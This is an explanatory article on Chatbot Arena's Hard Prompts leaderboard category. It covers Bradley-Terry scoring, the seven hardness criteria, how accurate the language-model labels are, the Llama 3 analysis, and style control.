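# The Hard Prompts Category of Chatbot Arena

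## How Chatbot Arena ranks models, and why it added a ranking for hard prompts

Hard Prompts is a leaderboard category on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. It ranks the same models as the main leaderboard, but uses only votes on prompts that a language model judges to meet at least six of seven criteria for hardness, such as requiring domain knowledge.

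LMSYS, a research group with roots at UC Berkeley, opened the site in spring 2023. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first ranking, which covered nine models and drew on about 4,700 votes, in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May 2023. A year later, LMSYS (2024) counted more than 800,000 votes and over 90 models. The site moved to its own web address in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It was later called LMArena, and took its present name, Arena, on 28 January 2026.

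### Battles and votes

The leaderboard ranks models using battles, in which a user types any prompt and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The user can keep chatting with both before choosing one of four votes: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it discards conversations in which a model's name or maker was revealed earlier.

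Chatbot Arena asks voters to compare two answers instead of scoring each one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) argued that a large crowd of strangers can't be held to one grading standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. Later evidence suggests this was a sensible choice. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million battles from May 2023 to August 2024 between models that had not changed over the period. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, so voters were getting harder to please. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. A leaderboard based on absolute scores would have moved unchanged models down over time.

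### From votes to scores

A pile of pairwise votes is not yet a ranking, because most models have met only some of the others, and have met them unequally often. The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for exactly this kind of data. It gives each model a single number, and the difference between two numbers fixes how often one model should beat the other. On the scale that the leaderboard uses, which comes from chess, the expected win rate of model A against model B is

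$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two Arena scores. Suppose A is 50 points ahead. The exponent is then −50/400 = −0.125, ten to that power is about 0.75, and 1/1.75 is about 0.57. So a 50-point lead means that A should win about 57% of the time, which is a good deal less dramatic than it may look on a leaderboard. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%. Only differences enter the formula: add 1,000 to every score and every prediction stays the same.

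To find the scores, the site looks for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable (maximum likelihood, in the statistician's term). Write $h = 1$ for a battle that A won and $h = 0$ for one that A lost, and let $p$ be the win rate that the formula predicts. The fit then maximises the sum, over all battles, of

$$h \log p + (1 - h)\log(1 - p)$$

A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so $h$ is one half for a tie, and the "win rate" above includes half of the ties. The site draws some pairs of models more often than others because battles between close rivals are more informative. Chiang and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to battles from pairs that the site drew rarely.

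For its first months, the leaderboard originally used Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjust both players' numbers a little after every game and so give recent games more influence. That makes sense for a chess player, who may improve or decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a progress report from December of that year, explained that it makes less sense for language models because a fixed version of a model doesn't get better with practice and the site has the full history of battles, so their order should not matter. The Bradley-Terry fit uses the same win-rate curve but treats all battles at once, and it gave steadier scores.

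### How sure the scores are

Each score comes with a confidence interval, which in 2024 was usually computed with the bootstrap. This procedure draws battles at random from the full list to make a new list of the same length, in which some battles appear more than once and others not at all, and then fits the scores again. After many repeats, the range that holds the middle 95% of a model's scores is its 95% confidence interval. A model with few votes gets a wide interval because its score depends heavily on which battles are drawn. The site's current code, which LMArena published as open source, still uses the Bradley-Terry model but computes the intervals from a formula, mostly because that is faster.

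Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues described, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. If one model's interval runs from 1,240 to 1,250 and another's from 1,245 to 1,260, the second does not lower the first's rank, because the intervals overlap. Since November 2025, Arena has given each model a unique position based on its score and shown beside it the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow.

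The interval reflects only the random variation in which votes were collected, so it doesn't show whether the prompts people happened to send are the right ones for ranking models.

### What a single score hides

A Bradley-Terry score gives each model a single strength for all prompts. A model's actual strength varies from prompt to prompt, so in practice the score is an average over whatever users type, much of which is easy. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, noticed that many first-time users open with a greeting such as "hello". When they limited each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts to 25 occurrences, they removed about 8.6% of all votes. A vote on two replies to "hello" still counts as a full vote, though it can have little to do with which model is more capable.

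Simple questions raise the same difficulty. Chiang and colleagues grouped the site's prompts by topic, took 30 from each of several topics, and compared the answers of GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) with those of Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weights model. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 86.7% on multi-threaded code in C and C++, but only 66.7% on poetry, 58.3% on travel plans, and 53.3% on films. One of the film prompts asked which of two films came out first. Both models answered correctly in nearly the same words, so even a careful voter could have learned little from comparing them. But when asked to write a word-guessing game about a snowman, GPT-4 produced a program and Llama 2 produced an outline of one.

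Thirty prompts is a small sample (the margin of error on the film figure is about 18 points either way), and another GPT-4 model, rather than users, judged the answers. If the judge favoured answers from GPT-4 models, it would inflate GPT-4's figures. But that bias would presumably affect films as well as code, so it cannot easily explain a gap of more than 40 points between the two.

If one prompt in five were like the Python games and the other four were like the film questions, GPT-4 would win about 62% of all battles, which would give it a lead of about 85 points on the leaderboard. On the games alone, the same formula would put it nearly 590 points ahead. The overall score summarizes the votes correctly, but a programmer could learn very little from it about the difference they would notice.

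The mix of prompts also changes over time, which can by itself change a model's overall score. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it turns into battles partway through. These chats tend to involve longer queries, harder prompts and more coding.

### A first attempt: 200 challenging prompts

The group had tried to identify demanding prompts well before it had a category for them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, released a million conversations between people and 25 models, held on the group's website between April and August 2023. To show one use of the data, they built a small benchmark, Arena-Hard-200. They called a prompt challenging if a good answer has to combine different kinds of knowledge and skill. Their example was a request to explain gravity to a ten-year-old, which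 requires knowing both physics and what a child will understand.

To find such prompts, they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to score prompts from Chatbot Arena conversations from 1 to 10 on their potential to test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. Then they checked the scores against real votes. Users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5-Turbo 52% of the time on 50 prompts that scored above 8, but only 22% of the time on 50 prompts that scored below 2. The final benchmark kept the 200 most challenging prompts, all of which had scored at least 9 from each of GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and GPT-4. With GPT-4 grading the answers, the benchmark showed a larger gap between proprietary and open models than MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark at the time.

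The check against votes is the valuable part, because it tied a language model's rating of a prompt to whether people could tell a strong model from a weaker one on it. But a single score out of ten is hard to inspect, since a 7 doesn't show what the prompt lacked. The seven criteria that came later are separate yes-or-no questions, so one can at least see which ones a prompt met.

### The Llama 3 puzzle

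Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024. After more than 50,000 battles, its 70-billion-parameter version, whose weights anyone could download, was near the top of the English leaderboard, level with the best proprietary models. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?*, published on 8 May, investigates why it ranked so high.

Llama 3 was also roughly level with these models in head-to-head battles. Excluding ties, it won 51.3% of its battles against Claude 3 Opus, 50.1% against Gemini 1.5 Pro, and between 47.7% and 50.7% against three versions of GPT-4. Given the number of votes, none of these win rates can be distinguished from 50%.

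LMSYS then used GPT-4-Turbo to count how many of the seven criteria each prompt met in 1,000 battles between Llama 3 and other leading models. Users, not GPT-4-Turbo, still decided which answers won. Llama 3's win percentage fell from the high 50s to the low 40s as prompts met more criteria. If the win rates at the two ends were 58% and 42%, Llama 3 was about 56 rating points ahead of its rivals on the easiest prompts and 56 behind on the hardest. The overall leaderboard had averaged these differences, so the models appeared evenly matched.

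A thousand battles spread over eight possible scores (0 to 7) average 125 per score, which leaves a margin of error of about nine percentage points on each. The overall trend is therefore more reliable than the change from any one score to the next. LMSYS also described the opponents somewhat inconsistently, as the top three models in the text and as the strongest six in the chart's caption.

To find out which kinds of prompts Llama 3 tended to win or lose on, LMSYS fitted a decision tree, which looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates wins from losses, splits the battles by the answer, and repeats the search within each part. The first split was on specificity, meaning whether the prompt asks for a specific output. On open-ended creative prompts, such as a request for the first chapter of a novel, Llama 3 won around 60% of the time against these top models. It did worse on closed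 questions that call for reasoning and have no practical application, mostly logic puzzles and mathematical word problems. A separate sorting of prompts by topic gave similar results, with high win rates for brainstorming and writing and low ones for mathematics and translation.

A prompt that scores more points is not necessarily harder. Writing a good first chapter of a novel is difficult, but a prompt for one scores few points because it has no specific requirements and needs no technical accuracy. Some of Llama 3's decline may therefore reflect a move from open tasks to closed ones rather than from easy tasks to difficult ones, and the analysis cannot separate the two. The effect on the leaderboard is much the same either way, since Llama 3's overall rank depended on how many prompts of each sort people had sent.

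LMSYS also checked whether duplicate prompts or a few very active voters could explain Llama 3's win rate. About 9% of the prompts in these battles were duplicates, but removing them changed no win rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. Giving every voter equal weight changed Llama 3's overall win rate only from 54.1% to 54.3%. LMSYS also looked at tone. Llama 3's answers were friendlier and more excited than its opponents' and had more exclamation marks, and these traits were somewhat more common in the battles it won. The difference was small, and the correlation doesn't show that tone caused the wins.

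In a sample of 3,500 battles, LMSYS classed about 27% of the prompts as hard. The other prompts therefore largely decide the overall ranking, but the site has hundreds of thousands of votes, so there are enough on hard prompts for a separate ranking.

### From analysis to category

When the site was new, in May 2023, Zheng and colleagues listed "fine-grained rankings on different task types" among their plans. But LMSYS lacked an easy way to sort the prompts until 19 April 2024, the day after Llama 3's release, when its *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced the seven criteria as part of the Arena-Hard pipeline, a method for picking benchmark prompts from the site's traffic. The Llama 3 analysis of 8 May applied the same criteria to battles that users had already decided. The post introducing the Hard Prompts category is dated 20 May and shows rankings as of 17 May.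 In it, Li and colleagues attributed the new category to growing interest in prompts that push the limits of current models. They did not mention the Llama 3 analysis, though all three of them had worked on it less than two weeks before.

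## How a prompt is classed as hard

A prompt enters the Hard Prompts category based on what it asks for, regardless of how well models answer it. A language model, the labeller, reads the prompt without any answers and decides which of seven criteria it meets. The number of criteria met is the prompt's hardness score, and a prompt that scores 6 or 7 is classed as hard.

### The seven criteria

When Li and colleagues launched the category, they wrote each criterion as one short question. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the "Arena-Hard paper", describes the method in full and gives a stricter labelling instruction in its appendix. *Chatbot Arena Categories* (Li, Chiang and colleagues), a later overview of all the site's categories, has a checklist close to the stricter version.

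| Criterion | Launch post: the prompt… | Stricter checklist: the prompt… |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | asks for a specific output | is well defined and unambiguous |
| Domain knowledge | covers at least one specific domain | tests knowledge and understanding of a domain |
| Complexity | has several levels of reasoning, components or variables | the same |
| Problem-solving | directly involves active problem-solving | requires the model to define a problem, then devise and carry out a solution |
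| Creativity | involves some creativity in the approach | the same |
| Technical accuracy | requires technical accuracy | requires a high degree of accuracy and precision |
| Real-world application | relates to real-world applications | the same |

The difference matters most for domain knowledge. Almost every question covers some domain (a question about cake covers baking), but far fewer questions test whether a model understands that domain.

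A third wording is in a script called *criteria labeling*, which another project has posted on the platform Hugging Face and which appears to be the one LMSYS used for its labels. Its instruction explains several criteria with examples, nearly all of them technical. The examples of a specific output include code, mathematical solutions and hardware recommendations, and those of real-world application include setting up a working system and writing practical code. A labeller can still give the specificity point to a request for a sonnet, but the examples steer it towards programming and mathematics.

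The script also determines some details that the published criteria don't specify. It joins all of a user's messages in a conversation before labelling them, so a conversation that opens with an easy question can still be classed as hard because of a demanding follow-up. The labeller must reply with only a list of criterion numbers. If the script can't find exactly one such list in the reply, it records that the prompt met no criteria, so these failures can only keep prompts out of the category.

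### From criteria to a score

Li and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to label more than a million Arena prompts. About 20% scored 6 or higher. Specificity, domain knowledge and real-world application were the most common criteria, while problem-solving and complexity were relatively rare. Since a hard prompt can miss at most one criterion, it has to meet at least one of problem-solving and complexity.

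The launch post lists ten prompts with their labels, including these:

| Prompt | Criteria met | Hardness score |
|---|---|---|
| "hello" | none | 0 |
| "what is cake" | real-world application | 1 |
| Ten sentences that end with "apple" | specificity, creativity, real-world application | 3 |
| The start of a story about a man with an iPhone in 1930s America | specificity, creativity, real-world application | 3 |
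| A home-made hydroponic solution for lettuce, with exact amounts | all except creativity | 6 |
| The Gaussian integral, step by step | all except creativity | 6 |
| A Python script whose lines rhyme in pairs when read aloud | all seven | 7 |

The labels come without reasons, but the reasons are easy to guess for the hydroponic solution prompt. The user wants exact amounts, so the answer must be specific and accurate. It also requires knowledge of plant nutrition, has to balance several nutrients at once, and should work in someone's home.

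The Gaussian integral is a stranger case. The prompt asks for

$$I = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x^2}\,dx$$

and the usual solution takes three lines. Squaring $I$ gives a double integral over the whole plane, switching to polar coordinates makes that integral easy, and it comes to $\pi$, so $I = \sqrt{\pi}$. This is a textbook exercise, and a model may well have seen the full solution many times in training. It still gets six points, one of them for real-world application, although the user mentions no application.

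The apple prompt scores only 3, even though a model that writes one word at a time has to steer each sentence towards a fixed last word, and anyone can see whether it succeeded. *Chatbot Arena Categories* lists a similar puzzle among its examples of hard prompts: a paragraph in which the second letters of the sentences spell "CODE". The same list includes a question about the best temperature for a windowless office at 50% humidity, which seems unlikely to reveal much about a leading model.

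### How separate the criteria are

A score of 6 out of 7 would be six separate pieces of evidence that a prompt is demanding if the criteria were independent, meaning that a prompt that met one was no more or less likely to meet another.

The Arena-Hard paper has the data to check this. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled 75,000 prompts, and the paper lists both the share that met each criterion and the share that reached each score. The following calculation is not in the paper, but it needs only those figures. Let $p_i$ be the share of prompts that met criterion $i$. If the criteria were independent, the shares with a score of 7 and of exactly 6 would be

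$$P(7) = \prod_{i=1}^{7} p_i, \qquad P(6) = \sum_{j=1}^{7} (1 - p_j)\prod_{i \neq j} p_i$$

The second formula adds up the seven ways of missing exactly one criterion. If the criteria were independent, then with the paper's rates about 4.2% of prompts would be hard (a score of 6 or more), and 0.4% would score 7. The actual share of hard prompts was 17.9%, more than four times as high, while the share scoring 7 was 0.2%, about half as high.

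Both gaps arise because the technical criteria tend to occur together, while creativity tends not to occur with them. Someone who asks for help with a broken program, for example, usually has a problem to solve in a specialist domain and wants a specific result with little room for error. Only about one hard prompt in 90 met all seven criteria, compared with the roughly one in ten expected if the criteria were independent. All four examples in the launch post with a score of 6 meet every criterion except creativity.

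In practice, then, the seven criteria mostly measure one thing, which is roughly whether the user has a technical problem to solve. The iPhone story would need three more points to count as hard, and could get them only from domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving and technical accuracy. A prompt for a very ambitious piece of fiction might earn three of those, but most fiction prompts wouldn't.

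The Arena-Hard paper acknowledges that the criteria may favour technical prompts. LMSYS had already cautioned in its Llama 3 analysis that the list of criteria might not be exhaustive. When it introduced the criteria, it also warned that the language models used to select prompts could bias the selection.

### Whether the score measures difficulty

The best evidence for the score is a test LMSYS ran in April 2024. LMSYS compared GPT-4's answers with those of Llama 70B, a weaker model, on 50 prompts at each score. GPT-4's win rate rose strongly with the score. The trend was similar when two other models were compared with weaker ones, Claude Sonnet against Claude Haiku and Mistral Large against Mixtral.

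With fifty prompts at each score, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points, so only the overall trend is reliable. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers and may have favoured GPT-4, but that can't explain the trend for the Claude and Mistral pairs, which included no OpenAI model. GPT-4-Turbo also penalised mistakes in code and mathematics more harshly than Claude 3 Opus did. Since high-scoring prompts are mostly technical, this may explain some of the widening gap.

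Human votes also give some support, because Llama 3's win rate against other leading models fell as the score rose. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked at votes more directly and found less encouraging results. It had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty of the prompts in 3,000 Arena battles from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0, but the draw rate showed no significant difference at any other rating. An overall rating from GPT-4.1 differs from a count of seven criteria, and a draw is only one sign that a prompt fails to separate models. Still, the result suggests that a language model can identify trivial prompts without being much good at ranking the rest by difficulty.

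LMSYS's test measures how well prompts separate strong models from weak ones, so even a perfect result would not quite show that the score measures difficulty. A prompt that every model fails is as hard as a prompt can be, but it does not separate strong models from weak ones. The Arena-Hard paper calls the same number a "quality score", which fits the evidence better.

Difficulty in the ordinary sense depends on who is attempting the task. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a definition that makes this explicit, the expected success rate. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so for a model $\pi$ and a question $q$ with correct answer $y^*$, the rate is the probability that an attempt $y$ is correct:

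$$s(\pi, q) = P_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q)}(y = y^*)$$

The same question can have a rate of 0.9 for one model and 0.2 for another, but its hardness score does not depend on the model $\pi$. The score also stays the same as models improve, so the Gaussian integral will keep its six points even after every model gets it right.

Difficulty labels can be tested against how often models fail. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) treats the average error rate of a group of models as each question's true difficulty, then calculates how closely the labels' ranking of the questions matches the ranking by error rate. LMSYS has not published such a test for the hardness score. It would be awkward to run because most Arena prompts have no answer key, so someone would have to decide what counts as a failure.

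Language models have proved mediocre judges of difficulty on problems that have an answer key. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) asked models to rate 60 graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them, and separately measured how often 38 models answered correctly. The correlation between a model's rating and its own accuracy was only −0.185. Accuracy was about 67% in each of the two quarters that the models rated easiest, 59% in the next and 38% in the hardest. The models could recognise many of the problems they would get wrong, but were poor at judging the relative difficulty of the rest.

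Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, but the models rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07). These were all graduate problems, so they varied much less in difficulty than Arena's prompts, which range from "hello" to a server configuration. A weak correlation among them doesn't rule out a stronger one across Arena's traffic, but it does make fine distinctions near the cut-off look doubtful.

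*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found something similar with human failures on school-style tests. GPT-4.1 predicted the measured difficulty of reading and writing questions with a weighted kappa of 0.578, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. ConvBERT, a smaller language model, reached 0.625. More capable models also tended to treat most questions as easy. Arena's list of criteria should be less prone to this problem than a direct request to rate difficulty, because whether a prompt requires technical accuracy, for example, doesn't depend on how easy the labeller finds it.

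### How accurate the labels are

The cut-off is sensitive to labelling errors, because missing one criterion is enough to exclude a prompt that meets exactly six.

In the Arena-Hard paper, the labeller was tested on 200 prompts and agreed with the majority of three other language models 85.6% of the time. The site later adopted a more systematic procedure called Label Bench, which Li and colleagues described in their overview of the categories. The developers first write a labelling instruction and test it by hand. One or more strong language models then label a random sample of 2,000 to 5,000 battles, and people may check some of these reference labels. The developers look for a smaller open model that can reproduce the labels without writing out its reasoning, since skipping that step saves time. They adjust the instruction until the results are good enough, then run the small model on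 the whole dataset.

Li and colleagues reported an accuracy of 96.1% for this procedure, but that figure is for the creative writing category. The labeller found 96.6% of the creative prompts (its recall), but only 66.7% of the prompts it tagged as creative were creative according to the reference labels (its precision). Together, these three figures imply that only about 7.5% of the sample was creative writing. The accuracy is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because a labeller that never used the tag would have been right more than 92% of the time.

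LMArena replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek-V3-0324, a newer open-weights model, after testing both against the labels of four other language models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and GPT-4.5. In the test, a prompt counted as hard if at least two of the four labelled it hard. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which LMArena published in July 2025, gives the figures for hard prompts.

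| Labeller | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 77.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 77.0% | 79.1% | 59.9% |

By this standard, the original labeller missed slightly more than half of the hard prompts, and nearly a quarter of the prompts it tagged as hard were not. The new labeller is better but still misses two in five hard prompts.

The standard is lenient, because a prompt counts as hard with only two of the four votes. Requiring three votes would shrink the set of hard prompts and could lower the share of them that each labeller appears to miss. DeepSeek-R1 is also closely related to DeepSeek-V3, so one of the four reference models may label prompts similarly to the new labeller.

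Agreement between language models doesn't show that they are right. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models converged on which questions are difficult, but their consensus differed from what students found difficult. Labels for the seven criteria may be less prone to this problem than estimates of student difficulty, but the July 2025 comparison could not have detected it, because all its reference labels came from language models.

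### Why the share of hard prompts has grown

Hard prompts made up about 20% of the million prompts in the launch post and 37.3% of those LMArena collected in the summer of 2025. Part of this increase comes from the new labeller, and the table above can be used to estimate roughly how much.

Each labeller's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 41% of the test sample was hard by the reference labels. The share that a labeller tags as hard is this figure times its recall, divided by its precision. That gives $0.41 \times 0.487 / 0.772 \approx 26\%$ for Llama 3 and $0.41 \times 0.599 / 0.791 \approx 31\%$ for DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the new labeller, therefore tags about 1.2 times as many of the same prompts as hard.

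If that ratio holds for the site as a whole, Llama 3 would have put the summer 2025 share at about 31% instead of 37%. The change of labeller would then explain about 6 percentage points of the 17-point increase, or a little over a third. LMArena used the change to explain a fall in the instruction-following category but did not estimate its effect on hard prompts.

Most of the rest is probably a real change in what people ask. Coding prompts also became much more common, and the site identifies those with keyword rules, which don't depend on the labeller. *Chatbot Arena Categories* found that the share of hard prompts had been rising since the site opened in 2023, well before the switch to DeepSeek. It also found more hard prompts during the school year, perhaps because of homework. The 2025 figure covers late May to late July, so the season is unlikely to have inflated it.

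The two percentages are not perfectly comparable, because the launch figure averages roughly the site's first year, when the share was still growing, while the 2025 figure counts only the first vote in each session. But the category is clearly no longer limited to a small minority of prompts. In November 2025 the site added a narrower category, Arena Expert, which LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes as limited to the hardest prompts from expert users.

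## How models rank on hard prompts, and what the votes can show

Arena computes the Hard Prompts ranking by fitting the Bradley-Terry model only to battles on hard prompts. The labeller determines which battles count, but users' votes alone determine which model wins, as Li and colleagues stressed at launch. The one exception is AutoEval, the automatic scores that Arena has shown since 30 July 2026 for models still waiting for human votes to accumulate.

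Scores are meaningful only relative to other models' scores in the same ranking, so a model that scores 20 points higher on hard prompts than overall hasn't necessarily done better on them. To see which models gained or lost, Li and colleagues gave one model the same score in both rankings and measured the others against it.

### Removing repeated prompts

LMSYS announced the Hard Prompts category and a cap on common prompts in the same post, but the cap applies to the whole site. It limits each distinct prompt to 25 occurrences. Only about one distinct prompt in a thousand exceeded that limit, but enforcing it removed 8.6% of all votes.

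The cap changes the overall ranking but hardly affects the Hard Prompts ranking, because "hello" meets none of the criteria for hard prompts.

Arena's changelog records stronger deduplication from July 2025, which thins out the most common 0.5% of prompts and removes about 10% of votes. It compares prompts by hash, a short code computed from the text, so it normally catches only exact repeats. This filtering could matter more for hard prompts, since people paste well-known puzzles into chatbots unchanged. It would presumably miss puzzles that people reword.

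### The cost of fewer votes

The width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. If a third of the votes are on hard prompts, the intervals for hard-prompt scores are about $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ times as wide as those for overall scores. A model with an overall interval of ±6 points would then have a hard-prompt interval of about ±10.

Hard prompts can make up for this if they also push the models' scores further apart. In *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* (November 2025), LMArena drew 20 random samples of the same size from all votes and from votes on hard prompts, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the top 30 models. The gap averaged 56 points overall and 66 on hard prompts.

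Hard prompts spread models out about 18% more, so each vote is more informative, and it would take roughly 1.4 ordinary votes ($1.18^2$) to match one. But the category has only a third of the votes, which makes its intervals 73% wider, and an 18% wider spread doesn't make up for that. Random error inflates both gaps, so the true difference in spread is probably larger than 18%, but it would have to be far larger to compensate. The Hard Prompts ranking should therefore distinguish fewer pairs of models than the overall ranking does, so the case for it has to be that it measures something different.

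### What changed at launch

On the English leaderboard of May 2024, Llama 3 8B was roughly level with GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, but it fell well behind on hard English prompts. On those prompts, Claude 3 Opus also overtook Llama 3 70B, and GPT-4o gained slightly. In a second comparison, which used the open model Mixtral 8x7B as a fixed baseline, Li and colleagues found notable gains for two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1, and Phi-3, a small model trained for reasoning.

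Llama 3 8B ranks lower on hard prompts, which fits the earlier finding that Llama 3 70B won on open-ended prompts and lost on closed technical ones. It is more surprising that GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1 rose, since both were old by then. Newer rivals may have improved most at pleasant conversation, which matters less on hard prompts.

### How far the ranking differs from the others

These shifts were real but not typical. In their October 2024 overview of the site's categories, Li and colleagues compared the leaderboards using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in reverse order, so it runs from −1 to 1.

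The correlations between categories were all fairly high. The rankings for hard prompts, coding and mathematics resembled one another more than they resembled the creative writing ranking, as expected, since the criteria for hard prompts mostly pick out technical problems. Some of this similarity arises because a vote on a difficult programming question counts in both the coding and hard-prompt rankings. The instruction-following ranking was the closest to the overall leaderboard.

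Some models were still stronger in some categories than in others. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did much better against the same rivals on mathematics and hard prompts than on other prompts, and it struggled with creative writing. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was exceptional at creative writing and weak at coding.

Two years later, the Hard Prompts and overall rankings are still similar. In Arena's Hard Prompts ranking of 22 November (Arena, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 1,547 points, two ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Neon, Meta's Muse Wonder and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 follow. The overall ranking of the same date has the same top five in the same order, and the same 14 models in its top 14. Of the 91 pairs among those 14 models, 14 change order between the two rankings, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.69. The correlation over all 427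 models on the list must be much higher, because models with scores this close swap places easily.

Further down, some models move a long way:

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54 | 41 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 96 | 142 |
| o3-mini (High) | 215 | 197 |
| Magistral Medium | 293 | 262 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 307 | 297 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 322 | 304 |
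| Llama 3 8B | 347 | 356 |

The specialist coding model and the models built for reasoning gain places on hard prompts, and the gap between GPT-4-0314 and Llama 3 8B is still wider there. Claude Fable 5.2, which is first in Arena's creative writing ranking, loses six places. Many models have similar scores, though, so a difference of a few dozen places in the middle of the list may reflect a modest difference in points.

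Hard prompts no longer separate the top models more than the overall ranking does. The top 15 models span 31 points on hard prompts and 34 overall. First place leads second by 7 points overall but by only 2 on hard prompts, which means an expected win rate of 50.3%. One likely reason is that the two rankings now share much of their data, since hard prompts account for 4.46 million of the 9.24 million votes (48%). This large share also reduces the loss of precision, so confidence intervals are about 1.4 times as wide on hard prompts as overall.

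### Whether voters can check hard answers

Voting on two solutions to an integral arguably takes expertise, unlike voting on a film recommendation. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argued in *JudgeBench* that human judgement becomes unreliable as tasks get harder, because people who can't check an answer may choose whichever looks more plausible or is longer.

In one of their examples, the user asks for the capacity of a noisy communication channel. Both answers use the correct formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+S/N)$, where $S$ is the signal power and $N$ is the noise power. The total output power is 2, of which 1 is noise, so the signal power is 1 and the capacity is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+1) = 0.5$ bits. The wrong answer uses the total output power as the signal power and gets $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+2) \approx 0.79$ bits. Both answers look competent, and a voter who doesn't know the difference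 between output power and signal power has little basis for choosing between them.

Tan and colleagues tested language models on such pairs, not people, so for human voters this is an argument and not a measurement. One of their results is suggestive all the same. GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 56.6% of pairs and solved 54.6% of the same problems itself, and three other models also judged about as well as they solved. If people are similar, a user who asks a question because they can't answer it is poorly placed to grade the replies. (Someone who asks for a script can at least run it.)

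In July 2026, Arena conceded that votes may miss factual errors because checking claims by hand is slow. It took about 130,000 battles from its text leaderboard, extracted the claims that could be checked on the web, and had search agents estimate how likely each was to be true. Across models, the correlation between factual accuracy and users' preference was positive but weak. Users generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual.

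This doesn't show that voters can't recognise errors. A refusal contains no false claims but deserves to lose, so even perfect voters would not rank models by accuracy alone. The audit also covered all kinds of prompts, not just hard ones, and it checked only claims that one can look up, which excludes a bug in a new program. Arena's remedy is an optional ranking that weights factual accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%.

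The spread of scores in LMArena's equal-sized samples is also evidence that votes on demanding prompts carry information. If voters were guessing, every model would win about half its battles and the scores would bunch together. The spread rules out guessing, but it would also appear if voters consistently favored answers that sounded impressive.

A comparison with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, is better evidence of competence because it uses a separate source of judgement. LMArena compared the benchmark's ranking with its own ranking on expert-level prompts. Five models appear in both, and the rankings agree on the order of nine of the ten pairs. LMArena didn't know whether GDPval tested Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning, and if it didn't, the count falls to seven. Five models are very few, but crowd votes and curated expert assessments at least don't produce opposite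 rankings.

### Style

In July 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked above models that many people considered much better, and users suspected that voters were rewarding its presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) addressed this with style control, which estimates the effect of presentation on votes and removes it from the scores.

The method adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

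$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. The four $z_k$ measure how the answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of each difference. The fit estimates the strengths and the effects together. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the length term accounts for that advantage, so it doesn't raise the estimated strength of a model that writes long answers.

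LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values, $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, and then normalises the result. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore gives 0.02 before normalisation for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

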